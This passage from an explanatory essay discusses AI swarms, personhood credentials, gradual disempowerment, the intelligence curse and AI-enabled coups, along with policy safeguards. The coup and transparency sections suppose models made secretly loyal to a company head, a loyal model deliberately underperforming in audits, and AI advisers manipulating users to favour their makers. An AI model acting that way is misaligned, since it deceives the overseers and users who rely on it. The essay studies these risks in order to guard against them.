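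A chatbot with secret political instructions is easier to detect than a swarm. As Velez and colleagues point out, the persuasion must appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors can send it the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers.

### Filters that the user controls

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest optional "AI shields" on people's own devices. A shield would label posts that probably came from a swarm, explain why, and let the user hide them. A personal agent could do this, and could also sort the journalist's 5,000 messages. But if it filtered too strictly, it might hide the one message from a source.

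Labels would probably weaken persuasion without stopping it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short warning that a chatbot was biased against the reader's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. But false warnings could work too, so a swarm might report real people as bots to make others distrust them. A filter protects only the person who uses it. If a resident filters out the 30 fake supporters of the bypass but the councillors believe them, the resident still has to live with the council's decision.

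### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Checking that each account belongs to a different person would address the quantity gap directly. In one design, an issuer such as a post office confirms once that an applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before, and puts a digital credential on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing who they are. It also produces a code that stays the same for that person on that site but is different on every other site, so the site can refuse them a second account.

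This makes fake voices more expensive but doesn't eliminate them, since people can sell or rent out their credentials and thieves can hijack accounts. If a credential cost $20 to rent, 10,000 voices would cost $200,000. That would be too much for most neighbourhood disputes, but not for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

Checks based on identity documents would exclude the millions of people online who have none, and iris or fingerprint scans create sensitive data that someone could steal. Rules that require real names would be worse, because they would expose dissidents and whistleblowers.

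Even the design without names would restrict such people. An official who already uses a site under her own name could not open a second, anonymous account there to report wrongdoing. If she used a pseudonym from the start, all her posts would appear under it, and tools that identify the people behind anonymous accounts work better the more a person has written. She would also have to trust that the issuer had built the system properly and that no government had forced it to keep extra records.

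A platform could reduce these drawbacks by letting anyone post but counting only verified people when it displays likes or decides what is trending. A whistleblower could still publish without being verified, while it would be harder for a swarm to look like a majority.

### Protecting public consultations

Officials can use simpler checks, but these also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email after receiving long AI-written submissions, some full of mistakes. People must now appeal by web form or post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes staff who worried about access for people who aren't "tech savvy" and noted that anyone could paste AI text into the form. Each appeal also costs €50, so 10,000 fake appeals would cost €500,000,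 but a fee like that also discourages people with a real complaint and little money.

Sending each commenter a confirmation request would burden honest people less. It would have caught the letters sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them, unless the campaign had also invented the email addresses. It would not have stopped a company from paying to recruit thousands of willing senders, which is legal lobbying in many places. To address that, officials need to know who paid. California's 2019 law on bots requires some automated accounts to disclose that they are automated, but that disclosure would not have told the air board who had hired Klink.

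Agencies could also give less weight to the number of letters, because a consultation is not a vote and 20,000 letters with the same complaint about a heater's cost contain only one argument. They could have an AI agent group the letters by argument and check the factual claims, so that a resident who sends the only letter about a flaw in the cost estimate gets as much attention as a campaign that sends thousands.

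## Whether many lost contests add up to concentrated power

Power becomes concentrated when a lasting shift lets a few people decide for many, who can no longer check or remove them. Whoever paid for the letters about gas heaters may have swung a vote, but that is far from governing California. Individuals losing more contests is a separate change, and either can happen without the other. If 10,000 landlords each win more deposit disputes, tenants are poorer, but no landlord gains control of the government. A general could also seize power in a country where shoppers had won all their refund disputes.

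*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The best-known attempts start from the observation that rulers and companies have always needed many other people.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without people's work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent.

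If AI can do the same work for less, a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that replaces them, and a country that keeps its officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. People then earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less to lose by ignoring voters. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that speed this up. Eventually people can no longer steer any of these systems or reverse the changes.

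This can happen without anyone planning it or ending up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power may pass to AI systems whose decisions are too fast and complex for people to oversee. Most people would then lose control without a small group gaining it. That might be worse than concentrated power, but it is a different outcome.

People might not feel poorer. If a household's income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, it could buy twice as much as before, but its share of all spending would fall to a fiftieth of what it was. Companies would have correspondingly less reason to care what the household wanted.

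The argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If a war or a chip shortage stopped progress halfway, employers would still need people for the remaining work, and those people might have more bargaining power than before. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment* itself, wages rise at first and collapse only later, though before automation is complete.

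Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of oil states. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power, through votes or revolt. Suppose a government spends $120,000 on a child's schooling and collects an extra $200,000 in tax over that person's working life, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI takes most of the jobs and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the government loses $100,000 on each pupil and needs another reason to fund schools.

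The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine acknowledge that the evidence for it is mixed. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109. Both rulers could afford hospitals, but Oman's had more reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that fear, because a state that can watch everyone cheaply can spot a revolt early and may have drones to put it down.

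Norway is the main exception among democracies. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, and the country had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is more encouraging than they allow, since several of the countries likely to earn the most from AI already hold free elections. They reply that few states are as well run as Norway. They also argue that AI would be a stronger curse than oil, because oil runs out and pumping it still takes workers.

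Their argument at least gives a warning sign that anyone can check. The curse would be setting in if income taxes shrank while AI companies' taxes rose towards the share of government revenue that oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia. That share is about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies averaged 11.5 per cent of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

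### Seizing power without helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes a much faster route to concentrated power. Anyone who wants to seize a country today has to persuade some soldiers to take part and others not to intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

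A plot is harder to carry out when it needs many human helpers. If it needs twenty officers and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along, the chance that all twenty do is only 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would stay near 90 per cent. The 12 per cent figure assumes that officers decide independently, but real officers watch each other, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. Even so, a plotter who can test an AI model's obedience in private has a much easier task than one who must approach twenty people, any of whom could report the plot.

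A head of state could demand that military AI follow his orders, and a frightened army might accept this during a crisis. The head of an AI company could tell the models that build the next model to make it secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until armies bought systems that contained it. A few people could also keep the best hacking models to themselves and use them to take over other people's weapons. Once in power, the plotters would have little to fear from a general strike, because machines could do the strikers' work.

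All of this requires AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when the report appeared. Public models are much better now, but armies would have to give loyal AI systems soldiers' jobs before those systems could replace soldiers who disobey. That depends on what AI can do, what governments buy and how carefully they test it.

### What everyday contests contribute

*Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes three ways power could become concentrated. Someone could seize power, someone could become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, or most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together. Each makes the others easier. For example, someone who controls a government can collect wealth and restrict information, and wealth can buy political influence.

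Whether one organisation could gain concentrated power through wealth depends on how fast it can outgrow the others. No company today earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income. If one reached 1 per cent and then grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would match the rest of the world combined after about 20 years. If it doubled every year, this would take about seven years. 80,000 Hours calls these economic routes quite speculative, and competitors and governments would have strong reasons to stop a company growing that fast.

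Everyday contests could supply some of the money, but who collects it matters more to the balance of power than how much people lose. If agents let companies take an extra $300 a year from each of 100 million households, the total would be $30 billion. Split among 10,000 companies, that would be $3 million each, and many of them would spend it competing with each other. If one platform collected it all, it would gain more than two fifths of what Amazon earned from advertising in 2025.

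These contests also produce information. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 specialists, imagines the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. This could happen without any customer losing a dispute, if people gave their leases, medical bills and complaints to agents that report to the companies.

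Losing can also make people less able to resist later. A worker who loses a quarter of her wages to a default judgment has less to spare for union dues. Some losses also become rules, as they did for the car dealers in Galanter's example. This is probably the most direct way separate contests accumulate, because a precedent binds people who were not involved in the original case.

Other losses go unnoticed. In Anthropic's staff market, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Voters can't punish a government for ignoring losses they don't know about. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers will also favour the companies that built them. It imagines people asking their agents about a merger between the two companies behind them, and the agents arguing persuasively that it serves the national interest. This is probably more dangerous than a chatbot that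 slips politics into other conversations, since in the basic-income experiment only openly discussing the policy changed people's views much.

Everyday losses to organisations would mostly make it harder for people to stop a concentration of power that had some other cause, since the losses themselves don't give anyone an army or a majority in parliament. Several of the arguments about concentrated power would therefore hold even if individuals won most of their contests.

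| Route to concentrated power | What has to happen | If individuals won most everyday contests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. | It would still hold. A tenant who always recovers her deposit can still lose her job. |
| Intelligence curse | States and companies earn their money from AI instead of people. | It would mostly hold, though people could defend their benefits for longer. |
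| Coup | Machines replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. | It would still hold, because plotters need obedient forces rather than defeated customers. |
| Overwhelming wealth | One company or country outgrows the rest. | It would hold if the money came from other businesses or from new technology. |
| Widespread confusion | People can't see what is happening or act together. | It would be much weaker if people won because they had capable and loyal agents. |

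### Rivals that check each other

Organisations spend much of their effort fighting each other, and individuals sometimes benefit. Perplexity defended its business against Amazon, and shoppers could keep using its agent. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about keeping Claude from being used for mass surveillance of Americans. As 80,000 Hours points out, almost everyone who is powerful today would lose if a rival came to control everything, so they will resist such a takeover as long as they can see it coming.

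Kulveit and colleagues reply that one institution's influence over another can harm people as easily as help them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes. Using one institution to correct another can also move the problem from one to the other. If AI took most jobs and the state paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their food, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. The pressure to replace people also affects companies, governments and cultural institutions at the same time, so all the checks could weaken together.

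These replies show that checks can fail, not that they usually do. Many governments, for example, eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising for them. The outcome probably depends on how many independent rivals remain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of what businesses used when they built on language models. According to *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), the cost of training and running AI has already made capital more concentrated. Three companies can still compete hard on price and safety, but they may also share interests that conflict with those of their users, such as keeping customers from suing as a group.

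### Unions, class actions and votes

Individuals have long made up for their weakness by organising. Unions, class actions and political parties can plan ahead and share costs, which gives their members some of the advantages of a repeat player. How well organising continues to work as AI spreads depends on where the group's strength comes from.

Strikes work because they cost employers money. If a strike costs an employer $1 million a day and the workers want a raise worth $10 million, the employer saves money by giving in once it expects the strike to last more than ten days. If agents can do 90 per cent of the work, the same strike might cost $100,000 a day, and the workers would have to convince the employer that they would hold out for more than 100 days. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect unions to lose bargaining power as AI alternatives appear. In the extreme case of a fully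 automated economy, 80,000 Hours argues, strikes would give workers no leverage.

Votes and lawsuits don't depend on anyone's work in this way. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, and a class action by a million customers is just as threatening if half of them have no job. Agents could also make these methods easier to use, for instance by finding the other 9,999 people who paid the same hidden fee. But legislatures and courts can narrow the right to sue or vote, whereas no law could remove an employer's need for workers. Nearly half of the AI companies' terms examined earlier already bar users from class actions.

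Elections could also continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass and what existing laws mean. 80,000 Hours adds that events may move too fast for elections to keep up. If the length of task that agents can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would grow roughly ten-thousandfold between elections four years apart. A government could then make its most important decisions about AI long before voters had a chance to judge them.

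Between elections, people can take part in public consultations, where AI could help them understand technical proposals and respond. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) accepts that unequal access to AI could reproduce existing inequalities, but argues for comparing this risk with the present situation, in which sophisticated parties already dominate. By that standard, even a mediocre AI agent could be an improvement for someone who has never answered a consultation. The paper also warns about agencies using their own AI to explain their proposals. An explanation that subtly favoured the agency's plan would influence people's replies.

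### The trade-off between wide access and misuse

If unequal access to AI helps a few people gain power, giving everyone the best models could reduce that advantage. It would also give those models to fraud rings and people who want to build biological weapons. Developers have also held back their strongest models partly because the models are hard to control. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities.

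Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody misuses it that year is 0.1 per cent with one holder, about 1 per cent with ten, and 63 per cent with 1,000.

Narrow access makes misuse rarer, but it also makes each misuse harder to resist, so each could do more harm. One offender among 1,000 equally equipped holders faces 999 others who may be able to stop the attack. A sole holder faces nobody with comparable tools, which is the situation Forethought fears most. A sole holder may also be more likely to misuse them, because the reward is greater and the risk of failure smaller.

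Which of these matters more depends on whether defenders can respond in time. They have some time to answer a false rumour or a hostile lobbying campaign, so it helps if many people have good tools. But a virus might kill a great many people before anyone could make a vaccine, even if everyone had equal access to the model that designed it. No single level of access suits both cases, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe.

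Forethought would set access separately for each capability:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Very few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first only those who secure critical systems, and others later |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning and strategy | The public where this is safe, and otherwise many independent groups, including every major party |

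This avoids much of the trade-off in everyday contests. A model's ability to read a lease, appeal against an insurer's refusal or compare prices is of very little use to a terrorist. The trade-off is harder to avoid when the same skill is useful to both sides. A model that can write a moving letter to an insurer can also write one that manipulates a lonely pensioner, and access rules can't separate the two uses unless they take into account who is asking and why.

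Sharing a dangerous model with a group of trusted institutions is a compromise. If a dozen auditors, agencies and legislators have it, none of them has a monopoly, and the number who could misuse it stays small. But a tenant or a journalist still has no access and has to rely on the institutions that do. Someone also has to choose those institutions, and a government that chose only its friends would in effect restore the monopoly.

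Drago and Laine would rather reduce the danger that makes restriction necessary. They want to protect the world against AI disasters first and then put AI into ordinary people's hands, because fear of disasters drives calls for central control. Forethought's order of access to hacking tools follows the same logic, since a tool that finds flaws is less dangerous after its first users have fixed most of them. But fixing the flaws takes time, and whoever has early access keeps an advantage until that work is done.

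### Limits on use, transparency and shared access

Forethought's rules for how AI companies use models internally are aimed mainly at the people in charge. A chief executive could ask for a model without safeguards or monitoring, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Forethought therefore recommends that companies require several people to approve access to such a model, and that they log how staff use AI and review the logs. A leader bent on seizing power might cancel these rules. But a company can't change its government contracts by itself, and Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if given an easy opportunity.

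*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly recommends that people be able to override AI that makes official decisions wherever the stakes are high, and that the AI's authority to decide expire after a set time. For example, a benefits office might let AI decide claims for two years, after which the legislature would have to vote to continue. An automatic end date is useful because unnoticed losses may not prompt anyone to demand a review.

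Companies can also train models to refuse to help people take power, as Forethought recommends. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to such requests. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests when users wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent when they wanted another party to lose power, and 23.6 per cent when they wanted to take another party's power for themselves.

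The models refused 41.3 per cent of requests to take power from a society but only 13.8 per cent of requests to take it from one person. At that rate, someone who asked for help against 1,000 people one at a time would get it in about 862 cases. A safeguard designed to detect dramatic seizures of power would therefore miss much of the power that accumulates through small contests. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent across models, so a user refused by one model could often try another.

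None of the test's requests specified how the user meant to get the power, and Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so models might respond differently in ordinary use. More refusals would not always be better. Employees who want help weakening a bullying manager's hold over their office are also asking for someone to lose power, and refusing them would protect the manager. Forethought suggests reviewing patterns of use over many sessions, which might reveal a company taking on 1,000 people one by one, but this would require the AI company to keep records of what its users ask.

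Transparency would let outsiders notice a problem before it became irreversible. Forethought wants companies to disclose what their models can do (including models used only internally), what instructions they train them to follow, and who uses how much computing power. Where publication would be dangerous, the information should still go to auditors and to legislators from every major party. *The Digital Gorilla* would add independent oversight bodies with subpoena power, which could compel companies to hand over documents. Even these measures might not expose a secretly loyal model, which could deliberately do badly in tests, especially if the auditors had only weaker models to test it with.

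For slower changes, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how complex laws have become. Such figures could reveal a trend that no single customer or voter would notice. They would not show how much influence is too little, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question.

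To widen access, *The Digital Gorilla* recommends that open, private and public models compete, and that governments build public AI infrastructure so that people don't depend entirely on companies. Public models would help a patient whose only other choice was an agent supplied by her insurer. Kulveit and colleagues want AI delegates that represent people faithfully in politics, as an agent advocate would in a purchase.

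Public control is also risky. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that people already in power can use AI to advance their own aims and weaken the democratic checks on them. 80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. This is why Forethought wants courts and legislators, as well as the executive, to oversee any national AI project, and would avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary.
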